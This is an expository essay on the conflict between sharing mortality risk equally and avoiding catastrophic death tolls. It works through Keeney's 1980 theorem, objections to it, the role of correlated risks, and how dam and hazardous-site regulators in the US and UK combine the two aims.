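# The conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally

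## Two aims in managing deadly risks

Governments that license power plants, maintain dams or write food safety rules have to compare policies under which some people may die. The most common measure is the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. Two policies with the same expected deaths can differ in who bears the risk and in how likely the deaths are to happen together. Risk equity is the preference for making people's chances of dying more equal while expected deaths stay the same. Catastrophe avoidance, also called catastrophe aversion, is the preference for a steady death toll over a small chance of a very large one, again with the same expected deaths. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined both aims mathematically in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) and showed that they conflict.

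In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson starts from a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor spoke of a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call those deaths a catastrophe. Because the two tolls differ in size, the comparison does not isolate the effect of many people dying at once. Stefánsson therefore adds an artificial example in which road traffic kills exactly one person every day, and each day brings a 1 in 155 chance of a train crash that kills exactly 155. Roads and trains then each have one expected death a day, so anyone who worries more about the trains must be responding to something other than the expected number of deaths.

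### Four prospects with one expected death

Two people are enough to illustrate both aims. Fishburn, in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), studied a two-person society in which different probabilities of four consequences can give the same number of expected deaths: both die, only the first dies, only the second dies, or neither does. In the table below, the two people are Ann and Bob, and each of the four prospects has one expected death.

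| Prospect | How it works | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance of 0 deaths | Chance of 1 death | Chance of 2 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One coin toss: both die or both live | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent risks | A separate coin toss for each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Opposite fates | One coin toss decides which of them dies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed victim | Ann dies for certain, Bob is safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

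An individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from the hazard. The last three columns show the death toll distribution, which is the probability of each possible number of deaths (here 0, 1 or 2, but more in larger populations). Expected deaths can be calculated from either the individual risks or the death toll distribution. For independent risks, the death toll distribution gives 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1, and the individual risks give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

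Beyond that total, the individual risks and the death toll distribution don't determine each other. Shared fate, independent risks and opposite fates have identical individual risks but three different death toll distributions. Opposite fates and fixed victim have the same death toll distribution, with exactly one death in each, but Bob's risk differs between them.

Someone who cares only about risk equity ranks fixed victim last and is indifferent among the others. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe ranks shared fate last and independent risks next to last, because both carry some chance of two deaths. Only opposite fates ranks at the top by both standards. This is possible because Ann's death rules out Bob's. Few hazards link people's risks in that way.

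The same thing happens with three people. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, takes his examples from food safety. Contamination may threaten everyone at once, with a small chance of an outbreak and a good chance of no harm. It may cause isolated cases that could strike anybody, or it may be dangerous mainly to the elderly. His idealised versions are a one-third chance that all three people die, the certain death of one person chosen at random, and the certain death of one particular person. An analyst concerned only with avoiding catastrophes puts the first prospect last and ranks the other two equally. If she is concerned only with unequal expectations, she puts the certain death of a particular person last and ranks the other two equally. Again, only the death of one person chosen at random is at the top of both rankings. Bovens notes, though, that real risks without a positive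 correlation are typically independent, and independent risks leave some chance that everybody dies.

### Making risks more equal

The case for risk equity is easiest to see when the people in danger are not the people who benefit, as may be true of a neighbourhood next to a power plant. Researchers define the aim exactly by adapting the Pigou-Dalton transfer from the study of income inequality, which moves money from a richer person to a poorer one without making the poorer one the richer of the two. The counterpart for risk is called an equalising transfer. If the more exposed person has individual risk p₁ and the less exposed person has p₂, a transfer of size δ changes these to p₁ − δ and p₂ + δ, where δ is at most (p₁ − p₂)/2 so that their order does not reverse. Expected deaths stay the same because one person loses exactly the risk that the other gains.

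If we start from fixed victim, a transfer of 1/2 gives Ann and Bob a risk of 1/2 each. How their risks are linked determines which of the three equal-risk prospects results. Keeney's conflict arises when the risks are independent.

People cannot transfer risk to one another as they can money. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) acknowledge an objection of this kind in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They answer that the definition does not require a physical transfer, only two available policies under which the same people face different risks, such as two sites for the same plant.

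Sharing risk more equally is not always fairer, and the case for it is strongest when people have not chosen the danger. Bovens imagines equal numbers of deaths from base-jumping, among a few daredevils, and from urban cycling, among many commuters. Risk equity alone would favor spending a safety budget on the base-jumpers, because their risk is more concentrated. Bovens thinks it reasonable to spend the money on the cyclists instead, since the jumpers chose the higher risk.

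### What makes one prospect more catastrophic than another

In this literature, one distribution of death tolls is "more catastrophic" than another with the same average if its possible tolls are spread more widely around that average. The term does not imply a very bad event, as "catastrophe" does in ordinary speech, or any particular number of deaths. Shared fate, for example, is more catastrophic than opposite fates, although it involves only two people and may kill neither.

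Keeney's original definition covers the simplest gambles, in which k people die with probability p and otherwise nobody dies. If two such gambles have the same expected number of deaths, pk, the one with the larger k is more catastrophic. In Stefánsson's example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one death for certain.

Later authors widened the definition to any pair of death toll distributions with the same expected deaths. One distribution is more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of it, meaning that it can be produced by moving probability outward from the middling tolls to the extremes without changing the average. With opposite fates, all the probability is on one death. Moving a quarter of it down to no deaths and a quarter up to two gives the death toll distribution of independent risks. Moving the remaining half outward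 in the same way gives that of shared fate, and expected deaths stay at 1 throughout.

The definition does not rank every pair of distributions. Bernard and colleagues give an example with three people and 1.8 expected deaths. Under one distribution, one person dies with probability 3/5 and all three die with probability 2/5. Under the other, nobody dies with probability 1/5, two die with probability 3/5 and all three die with probability 1/5. The death of all three is more likely under the first distribution, but at least two deaths are more likely under the second. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so a policymaker told to choose the less catastrophic policy could not use the definition to decide between them. Comparing variances would not help either, because both are 0.96.

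Economists represent attitudes to the spread of possible death tolls with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each toll d. They rank policies by expected utility, the average of those values weighted by probability. If u is a straight line, such as −d, every death counts the same and only the expected number of deaths matters. If u is concave, such as −d², each further death is worse than the one before. The expected utility is then −1 for opposite fates, −1.5 for independent risks and −2 for shared fate, so the ranking favours avoiding catastrophes. If u is convex, such as −√d, each further death adds less to the loss than the one before. The three values are then −1, about −0.85 and about −0.71, so shared fate ranks first. Bernard and colleagues define one distribution as more catastrophic than another with the same mean if no concave function gives it a higher expected utility.

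A utility function over deaths depends only on the number of deaths, so it must assign the same value to opposite fates and fixed victim. It can favour equal risks only indirectly, through their effect on the distribution of the death toll. Keeney proved that, when risks are independent, any such function that favours equal risks must be risk prone (convex).

It is disputed whether society should be averse to spread at all. Stefánsson supposes that Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract replacements, so losing both would be far more than twice as bad as losing one. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they are thinking of such knock-on harms, in particular the danger that a disaster for one generation poses to the next. Once the analysis includes everyone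 affected, including future people, Fleurbaey sees no further reason to avoid a risk merely because everyone would suffer it together. The village example fits this reply quite well, since the table omits the villagers who would lose their doctors, and their loss explains most of the intuition. Stefánsson similarly concludes that Keeney's definition is plausible only if "fatality" stands for losses much broader than the deaths themselves.

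Stefánsson also points out that the definition needs precise probabilities. Nobody has these for artificial intelligence or geo-engineering, two risks that people routinely call catastrophic, so the definition does not determine whether either is more catastrophic than some alternative.

### Before and after the outcome is known

Each aim corresponds to a different way of judging a policy. Judging a policy ex ante means first assessing each person's prospects and then combining those assessments. Risk equity is an ex ante aim because it depends only on how Ann's chance of dying compares with Bob's.

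An ex post judgement first assesses each possible outcome for everyone together, then weights each assessment by that outcome's probability. Catastrophe avoidance is an ex post aim because it depends on how many people die in the same outcome.

Bovens calls "ex post" an ill-chosen name, and it does mislead. Both judgements take place before anyone knows what will happen.

Equality can also be judged ex post, by outcomes rather than chances. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Winkler distinguished the equity of the process that exposes people to danger from the equity of the deaths that follow. Opposite fates gives Ann and Bob equal chances but very unequal results. Someone who wanted equal results would choose shared fate, the most catastrophic of the four prospects. Without qualification, "risk equity" means ex ante equity.

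### Where the question arose

Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) begins with large industrial projects such as power plants, which can kill members of the public through everyday pollution as well as accidents. Often a small group bears the risk while a different group benefits. Keeney observed that two common indicators at the time, the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths, do not promote equity.

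Regulators faced the same difficulty. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, recommended that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". Safety rules for hazardous sites now commonly set a ceiling on individual risk and a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people.

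American dam regulation combines the two aims. The US energy regulator, FERC, applies its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) to the dams it oversees. The guidelines treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 or more for the most exposed person as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. They also limit the probability of accidents according to how many people they would kill. FERC derives its ceilings from a principle of equity that would place everyone on an essentially equal footing in the risks they face. It also holds that society is more averse to many deaths in a single event than to a larger total from many small accidents. However, a ceiling falls short of risk equity because it protects the most exposed person but allows any amount of inequality below that level.

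The criteria for large accidents can also fall short of strict catastrophe avoidance. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 federal dams and dikes in the western United States. If a failure would kill up to 10 people, the case for action strengthens once the yearly probability of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. For 100 deaths, the threshold drops to 1 in 100,000, and the Bureau says it generally holds dams capable of mass casualties to a higher standard. But both thresholds come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, so over this range they limit expected deaths and are neutral about how those deaths are spread.

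For dams that could kill 1,000 or more people, the threshold stays at 1 in a million because the Bureau judges that further spending would bring diminishing returns. A dam that could kill 10,000 people can therefore meet the threshold with 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the figure for the smaller dams. The Bureau partly compensates by expecting more safety measures, where practicable, as the potential toll rises.

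British practice has also leaned towards expected deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, repeated the principle that both individual risks and wider societal concerns must count. It also told inspectors that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and that they should rely on expected deaths instead. The policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, but the broader 2001 framework behind it remains in place, and in 2025 HSE said that it did not intend to change the principles.

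## Keeney's proof that equal risks and catastrophe avoidance conflict

Opposite fates gives Ann and Bob equal risks and rules out a double death, but only because one coin toss decides what happens to both. Many everyday dangers, such as road accidents, affect people more or less independently. In 1980, Keeney published two papers on what a society can consistently want when it faces such dangers. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, he looked for utility functions over the number of deaths that fit various attitudes to risk equity. In *Equity and Public Risk*, he proved that equity conflicts with catastrophe avoidance.

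### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Society's utility depends only on the number of deaths. It makes no difference who dies or how people shared the risk beforehand.
2. Society chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. People's risks are independent, both before and after a policy changes them.
4. Society prefers every equalising transfer, whichever two people it involves and whatever risks everyone else faces.

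An agency reasons roughly this way if it only counts deaths and has a settled view of how bad each total would be. The risks must be independent after the change as well as before it, because a policy that equalises risks may also link them. The proof relies heavily on the words "every" and "whatever" in the assumption about equalising transfers, although that assumption looks like a plain statement of risk equity.

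### The proof

The conflict already appears with two people. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because adding a constant to a utility function does not change how it ranks policies. Fixed victim, in which Ann dies for certain, then has expected utility u(1). Independent risks of one half have expected utility ½u(1) + ¼u(2). A society that favours risk equity prefers the independent risks, so

½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), which rearranges to u(2) > 2u(1).

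Both sides are negative, so the inequality means that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Shared fate is worth ½u(2) and opposite fates are worth u(1), so shared fate is better exactly when u(2) > 2u(1), which is the same inequality. A society that would rather give Ann and Bob independent risks than doom Ann must therefore prefer an even chance that both die to the certainty of one death.

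For a larger population, take any two people with risks p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the higher, and shift an amount δ from the first to the second. The chance that both die goes from p₁p₂ to (p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ), an increase of

δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ).

This is positive because an equalising transfer never exceeds half the gap between the two risks. Expected deaths stay the same, so the chance that neither person dies must rise by as much as the chance that both die, and the chance that exactly one dies must fall by twice that amount. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, a transfer of 1/4 changes risks of 3/4 and 1/4 to 1/2 each. The chance of two deaths and the chance of none each rise from 3/16 to 4/16, and the chance of exactly one falls from 10/16 to 8/16.

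Suppose that k other people die. The total is then k, k + 1 or k + 2, depending on what happens to the pair, and the transfer changes expected utility by

δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ) × [u(k) − 2u(k + 1) + u(k + 2)].

Since the first factor is positive, society gains from the transfer only if the bracket is positive too. Nobody knows k in advance, so the change in expected utility depends on the bracket's average over the possible values of k. But society is supposed to welcome equalising transfers whatever risks the others face, even when k of them are certain to die and the rest are safe. The bracket must therefore be positive for every k. That means u(k + 2) − u(k + 1) > u(k + 1) − u(k), so u must be convex, or risk prone.

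The last step shows that convexity conflicts with Keeney's definition of catastrophe avoidance. A gamble that kills k people with probability p, and otherwise nobody, has expected utility p × u(k). This equals m × u(k)/k, where m = pk is the expected number of deaths. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the gamble with the smaller k when m is the same, so their u(k)/k must fall as k rises. But u(k)/k is the average change in utility per death, and it rises under a convex function because each additional death does less harm than the average of those before it. With u(k) = −√k, for instance, it goes from −1 for one death to about −0.71 for two and −0.58 for three. The ratio can't both rise and fall, so no utility function satisfies both aims.

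Keeney's contradiction rules out a catastrophe-avoiding society that welcomes every equalising transfer, but such a society can still welcome some of them. Suppose a society of three people assigns utilities of 0, −1, −4 and −6.3 to zero, one, two and three deaths. Its utility per death falls from −1 to −2 to −2.1 as deaths increase, so it avoids catastrophes in Keeney's sense. If the third person is safe, the society would rather let Ann die for certain than expose Ann and Bob to independent risks of one half, because −1 is better than −1.5. If the third person is certain to die, it prefers the equal risks, because −3.825 is better than −4. The wider definition of catastrophe avoidance rules out such a preference, because it requires a concave function, and with independent risks a strictly concave function makes every equalising transfer a loss.

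### One death among a hundred people

Keeney's paper prompted a reply within two years. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott restated his contrast as a choice between the certain loss of one life in a population of N and an independent risk of 1/N for each person. Risk equity, in Keeney's analysis, favours the independent risks, and catastrophe avoidance favours the certain loss (as did most of the people they asked). With 100 people, the two options have these death toll distributions:

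| Number of deaths | One certain death | Independent risks of 1/100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0.018 |

The chance that nobody dies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, and the chance of exactly one death is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹. That leaves a chance of 0.264 that two or more people die, the figure Rheinberger and Treich (2016) give in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. The chance that all 100 die is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, which is negligible.

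If one particular person is certain to die, 99 equalising transfers turn that option into the other. That person starts with a risk of 1 and passes 1/100 to each of the other 99 people in turn. Each transfer narrows the gap in risk between two people and makes the number of deaths slightly more variable.

With the concave function −d², the certain death has a utility of −1 and the independent risks have an expected utility of −1.99, so the certain death is much better. With the convex function −√d, the figures are −1 and about −0.77, and the ranking reverses. The preference for the certain death follows from Keeney's own definition of catastrophe avoidance, without assuming that u is concave. If u(k)/k falls as k rises, two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, three are more than three times as bad, and so on. Any gamble with one expected death and some chance of more than one is therefore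 worse than one certain death.

Mathematicians knew the statistical fact behind the conflict long before Keeney applied it to public safety. In *Demonstration Élémentaire d'une Proposition Générale de la Théorie des Probabilités*, published in 1846, Chebyshev studied a series of trials with different chances of success. He showed that the probability he was calculating depended on the chances in any two trials only through their sum and their product. An equalising transfer keeps the sum fixed and raises the product, which in Keeney's proof is the chance that both people die.

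*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) went much further, showing that for a fixed expected number of successes, the expected value of any strictly convex function of that number is highest only when every trial has the same chance of success. If we read "success" as "death", a society with a strictly convex utility function does best when everyone has the same risk, and one with a strictly concave function does worst. Bernard and colleagues also point to analogous results in *Generalized Convex Inequalities* (Karlin and Novikoff, 1963).

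Hoeffding also proved that equal risks minimise the chance of the toll falling within any range that contains the expected number of deaths, other than the range from zero to everyone. In the example with 100 people, the chance of three or more deaths is about 0.079 when risks are equal, and no other way of dividing one expected death among 100 independent risks makes it higher. So the objection to equal risks does not depend on choosing a particular concave function. Someone who only wanted to minimise the chance of three or more deaths would also choose unequal risks.

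### How large the conflict can be

Although the direction of the conflict is certain under Keeney's assumptions, its size is limited. A person with risk p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the death toll, and the variances of independent risks add up. For the whole population,

variance = expected deaths − sum of the squared individual risks.

The variance therefore cannot exceed the expected number of deaths. If N people share m expected deaths equally, the variance is m − m²/N. With one expected death, the variance is 0.5 when two people share the risk, 0.9 when ten do and 0.99 when a hundred do.

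When expected deaths are fixed, the sum of squared risks is a natural measure of inequality, because it is largest when a few people bear all the risk and smallest when everyone bears the same risk. The formula shows that any decrease in this sum increases the variance by the same amount.

Suppose a hazard causes 100 expected deaths a year in a city of a million people. At one extreme, 100 particular residents are certain to die, so the variance is zero. At the other, everyone has an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, so the variance is 99.99 and the standard deviation is about 10. In most years, between 80 and 120 people would die, and the chance of 200 or more deaths is below 1 in 10¹⁶. With the utility function −d², moving from complete inequality to complete equality lowers expected utility from −10,000 to about −10,100, a loss of 1 per cent. Steeper functions produce larger losses, but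 only by penalising ordinary fluctuations around 100.

A second hazard kills all million residents with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise harms nobody. Expected deaths are again 100 and each resident's risk is again 1 in 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 10,000 and the expected utility is −100 million. When people speak of a catastrophe, they usually fear something like this hazard, and independent risks cannot come close to it.

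Keeney's theorem sounds more alarming than it is because "more catastrophic" has a technical meaning. Rheinberger and Treich treat a catastrophe as a "bunching of fatalities", whether or not the deaths have a common cause or happen at the same time and place. Keeney's theorem assumes that risks are independent, so the deaths have no common cause and any bunching is bad luck, as when two strangers die in unrelated car crashes in the same year. A planner who dreads another Kaprun need not worry much about such coincidences. But a planner who cares about the spread of the annual death toll for its own sake has to accept the conflict, though it may be small.

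### Does wanting fairness mean liking risk?

There is also a more basic doubt about the utility function in Keeney's theorem. Because it depends only on the death toll, it gives the same value to opposite fates and fixed victim, a pair of cases that Rheinberger and Treich discuss as an example by the economist Peter Diamond.

Ann and Bob each have a risk of one half under both opposite fates and independent risks, so equality gives no reason to prefer either. The same convex function still ranks independent risks higher, because their death toll is more spread out.

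The choice involving 100 people has the same defect. Hammerton and colleagues say that the one person certain to die is "as yet unidentified". If a fair lottery will pick the victim, everybody already has a risk of 1/100, so there is no inequality to remove. A planner who cared only about expected deaths and risk equity should be indifferent between the lottery and the independent risks. But Keeney's equity condition requires the planner to prefer the independent risks, even though each person's risk is the same in both cases.

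In *Equity in Risk Bearing*, Broome (1982) objected to the framework, arguing that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, whose expected value ranks gambles, are incompatible with valuing fairness and led to an invalid conclusion about risk proneness. Diamond's example shows the incompatibility. Suppose that Ann's death and Bob's death are equally bad, with a utility of −1 each. Tossing a coin between them then has an expected utility of −1, the average of the two, so it is no better than picking Ann outright. Someone who thinks the toss is better because it is fairer must value it above −1, but an average of two utilities cannot exceed both of them.

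Letting utility depend on who dies would not help, since the calculation already allows for that. Changing the curvature of the utility function would not help either, because exactly one person dies in every case. So a person can want risk divided fairly without wanting to gamble on the number of deaths, and Keeney's inference from the first preference to the second fails as an account of what fair-minded people want.

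Defenders of expected utility can answer this objection by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "Ann dies after a fair toss" counts as less bad than "Ann dies because an official chose her". Expected utility can then favour the fair toss, but utility no longer depends only on the number of deaths, so Keeney's theorem no longer applies. Keeney moved in this direction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, where he and Winkler included equity in the utility model alongside loss of life.

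Broome's criticism defeats the claim that a society which wants equal risks must be risk prone, but the two aims still conflict in the version of the result that Bernard and colleagues prove. They measure equity by the individual risks and catastrophe by the distribution of the death toll, so no single function has to represent both. Deaths among people outside the transfer add an independent background number to the toll. Averaging a concave function over that number leaves it concave, so only the two people in the transfer matter. For two people with fixed expected deaths, a distribution is more catastrophic if it has a higher variance, and the transfer raises the variance by 2δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ). Any equalising transfer between independent risks therefore makes the death toll more catastrophic, regardless of society's attitude to equity or catastrophe.

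In this form, the result describes the options open to a planner and does not show that the planner's values are incoherent. A planner can consistently care about both sharing risk fairly and avoiding large tolls, and give up some of one for the other. Rheinberger and Treich add that a decision maker cannot learn from the theorem which attitude to take towards catastrophe.

Keeney's theorem compares only policies with the same expected deaths. It therefore does not support a 1990 conclusion by Lichtenstein and colleagues, quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, that only one of three goals is achievable: minimising deaths, sharing risk equally or avoiding catastrophes. If a safety measure halves everyone's independent risk in a population of 100 from 2/100 to 1/100, expected deaths fall from two to one and the variance in deaths falls from 1.96 to 0.99, while risks remain equal. The conflict arises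 when policies differ only in who bears a given amount of independent risk.

### Can risk be shared like income?

Another criticism is that the definition of equality Keeney's successors borrowed from economics wrongly treats mortality risk like income (Cox, 2012, *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*). Bernard and colleagues reply to Cox that an equalising transfer need not be physical. Their reply also applies to Keeney's proof, which only compares two policies and does not depend on how one could be turned into the other.

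Cox mainly criticized the use of income measures such as the Atkinson index to compare the inequality of health risks. The index gives extra weight to people with low values of whatever it measures. These are the worse off when it measures income, but simply replacing income with risk wrongly gives the extra weight to the better off. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, accept some criticisms of existing applications but see no reason to abandon the approach. They set out preferences under which tools designed for income can properly rank distributions of harms.

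Keeney's proof avoids the problem with the index. A transfer that brings two people's chances of dying closer together also brings their chances of surviving closer together by the same amount, so it makes no difference whether the analyst treats risk as a bad or survival as a good.

Cox raises a more serious difficulty by arguing that comparisons of individual risk should account for its many dimensions and its changes over time. Suppose that a chemical plant exposes Ann to a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 and Bob to 1 in 1,000, while Bob's job adds another 5 in 1,000. (Adding risks this small is accurate enough.) Moving the plant so that each faces 2 in 1,000 from it would count as an equalising transfer. But Ann's total risk would fall from 3 to 2 in 1,000 and Bob's would rise from 6 to 7, so the gap would widen. If the plant's risks to Ann and Bob are independent, the death toll from the plant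 would also become slightly more catastrophic. A regulator who examined only the plant would see a gain in equity, but the move would make matters worse by both standards. Comparing total risks would reveal the mistake, but the regulator would need to know about dangers outside its control.

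## When people's risks are linked

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but when a disaster kills many people at once, their deaths usually have a common cause. A dam failure, for instance, endangers everyone downstream. Bernard and colleagues dropped this assumption and studied how an equalising transfer of risk affects the death toll when it may also change how people's risks are linked. For two people, they found that the conflict remains if the correlation between their risks stays the same, but that a large enough fall in correlation can cancel or reverse it.

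### Correlation between two risks

The correlation ρ between two people's risks measures how strongly their deaths tend to coincide. If Ann's risk is p₁ and Bob's is p₂, then

chance that both die = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the correlation is zero, the two risks are independent and the chance that both people are harmed is p₁p₂. A positive correlation raises that chance and a negative one lowers it.

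If the correlation rises while the individual risks stay fixed, the chances that both people die and that neither dies rise, while the chance of exactly one death falls, as in Keeney's proof. So for two people with given risks, a higher correlation, a higher chance of dying together, a larger variance in the number of deaths and a more catastrophic death toll are equivalent.

In the main example that Bernard and colleagues use, Ann's risk of death is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8. That probability rises to 1/4 if Bob dies only when Ann does, and falls to zero if he dies only when she survives. These are the limits, because the chance that both die can't exceed the smaller risk or fall below zero. The correlation between the deaths must therefore lie between about −0.58 and 0.58. When two risks add up to more than 1, the lower limit on the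 chance that both die is their sum minus 1. The correlation can range from −1 to 1 only when both risks are 1/2.

When deaths are rare, the correlation between two people's deaths can hardly fall below zero. If Ann and Bob each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.0001, but the highest is still 1. If their risks are independent, the chance that both die is 1 in 100 million. The lowest correlation would reduce that chance to zero, while the highest would raise it to 1 in 10,000.

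### The critical correlation

An equalising transfer of size δ raises the product of the two risks by δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), which is why independent risks produce Keeney's conflict. A fall in correlation can offset the increase. To find out how large a fall is needed, Bernard and colleagues set the chance that both die after the transfer equal to the chance before it. Solving for the new correlation gives the critical value

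ρ* = {ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] − δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)} / √[(p₁ − δ)(1 − p₁ + δ)(p₂ + δ)(1 − p₂ − δ)].

The transfer makes the death toll more catastrophic if the new correlation is above ρ* and less catastrophic if it is below. If the two are equal, the toll doesn't change.

In the example, a transfer of 1/8 gives Ann and Bob a risk of 3/8 each. Their risks were independent, so the first term in the numerator is zero and the second is 1/8 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/64. The denominator is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, so the critical correlation is −1/15.

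An eight-sided die can represent one way Ann's and Bob's risks could be linked. Before the transfer, both die on a 1, only Ann dies on a 2, 3 or 4, only Bob dies on a 5, and both live on a 6, 7 or 8. The transfer makes Bob die instead of Ann on a 4. Ann's risk falls by 1/8 and Bob's rises by 1/8, but the number of deaths on each face stays the same, so the distribution of the death toll does too. The correlation between their deaths is now exactly −1/15.

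Other ways of assigning three faces to each person change the toll. Ann and Bob never die together if they have no face in common, and they always live or die together if they have the same three. The table also includes independent risks of 3/8, which would need a die with more faces.

| Situation | Correlation | Chance of 0 deaths | Chance of 1 death | Chance of 2 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
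| Before the transfer, independent | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After, still independent | 0 | 0.391 | 0.469 | 0.141 |
| After, one face switched from Ann to Bob | −1/15 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After, never die together | −3/5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After, always die together | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |

All four situations after the transfer are equally fair by the standard of risk equity. Equalising the risks while keeping them independent raises the chance of two deaths by only 1/64, but that chance can be anywhere from 0 to 3/8 depending on how the risks are linked.

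The link matters even more when risks are small. Suppose two people face yearly risks of death of 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a transfer changes these to 2 in 1,000 each. If the risks are independent, the chance that both people die rises from 3 to 4 in a million. If the transfer also creates a correlation of just 0.01, the chance rises to about 24 in a million.

### Cases in which the conflict always returns

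An equalising transfer between two people always makes the toll more catastrophic if their correlation stays the same or rises. When the correlation is zero or positive, this follows from the formula for the chance that both die, because the transfer increases both the product of the risks and the square root that multiplies ρ. When the correlation is negative, the larger square root lowers that chance, but Bernard and colleagues prove that this reduction never outweighs the increase from the product, because there is a limit to how negative the correlation can be. For example, if risks of 0.8 and 0.3 have a correlation of −0.5, the chance that both people die is about 0.148. Equalising the risks at 0.55 without changing the correlation raises it to about 0.179.

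A transfer also can't improve the toll if the two people's deaths already coincide as rarely as possible, because the minimum chance of both dying depends only on the sum of their risks, which the transfer doesn't change. Their deaths coincide this rarely whenever Ann is certain to die or Bob is perfectly safe. A transfer can then at best leave the toll unchanged, as in the move from fixed victim to opposite fates. Bernard and colleagues still count these cases as part of the conflict, because their definition of "more catastrophic" includes an unchanged distribution. But when the toll is unchanged, the transfer makes risk more equal without raising the chance that both people die.

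The maximum chance of both dying, by contrast, equals the smaller risk, so every equalising transfer raises it. If the policy leaves the two people as closely linked as their new risks allow, the chance of both dying must therefore rise. For example, changing risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.55 each raises the maximum from 0.3 to 0.55.

### More than two people

A single correlation fully describes the link between two risks, but no single number does this for larger groups. *Increasing interdependence of multivariate distributions* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2012) compares five definitions of what makes one set of variables more interdependent than another. All five are equivalent when there are two variables. With three variables, only two of the definitions remain equivalent, and with four or more, no two are.

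Negative dependence is especially awkward because three people's risks can't all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another. Bernard and colleagues overstate this point when they write that if one risk is negatively correlated with two others, those two must be positively correlated. A counterexample is a lottery that picks exactly one of three people to die, where every pair of risks has a correlation of −1/2.

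The most and least catastrophic tolls are still easy to describe using a dial with a circumference of 1. Each person has an arc of the rim as long as their risk of dying. A spinning pointer stops at random, and everyone whose arc contains the stopping point dies. If all the arcs start at the same place, a person dies whenever anyone with a shorter arc does. This is the most catastrophic arrangement possible for those individual risks.

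For the least catastrophic arrangement, we lay the arcs end to end, going around the dial again if necessary. The number of arcs covering each point then varies by at most one around the dial. If the expected number of deaths is a whole number, exactly that many people die. Otherwise the toll is always one of the two nearest whole numbers. Bernard and colleagues prove that every other arrangement of the same risks falls between this arrangement and the most catastrophic one.

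They illustrate the range with three people whose risks of death are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so the expected number of deaths is 1.25. In the most catastrophic arrangement, all three die with probability 1/4, two die with probability 1/4 and nobody dies with probability 1/2. In the least catastrophic, two die with probability 1/4 and one dies with probability 3/4. The variance in the number of deaths is 27/16 in the first case and 3/16 in the second. If no two people's deaths are correlated, it is 11/16.

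Several arrangements usually lead to the least catastrophic toll, according to *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* (2025). Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each have a risk of 0.4. The least catastrophic toll is then one death with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. In one arrangement, from Fontana and Semeraro's *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2025), only Ann and Bob ever die together. Their correlation is about 0.17, while Cara's correlation with each of them is about −0.67. Dividing the 0.2 probability of two deaths equally among the three pairs would make every correlation about −0.39 without changing the toll. So a positive correlation between two people does not show that the group's toll could be less catastrophic.

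#### What a transfer does in a larger group

The critical correlation still applies in a larger group if, as Bernard and colleagues assume, the transfer between Ann and Bob can alter only three probabilities: that Ann dies alone, that Bob dies alone, and that the two of them die without anyone else. The transfer then doesn't affect deaths in the rest of the population, so the two-person result still holds.

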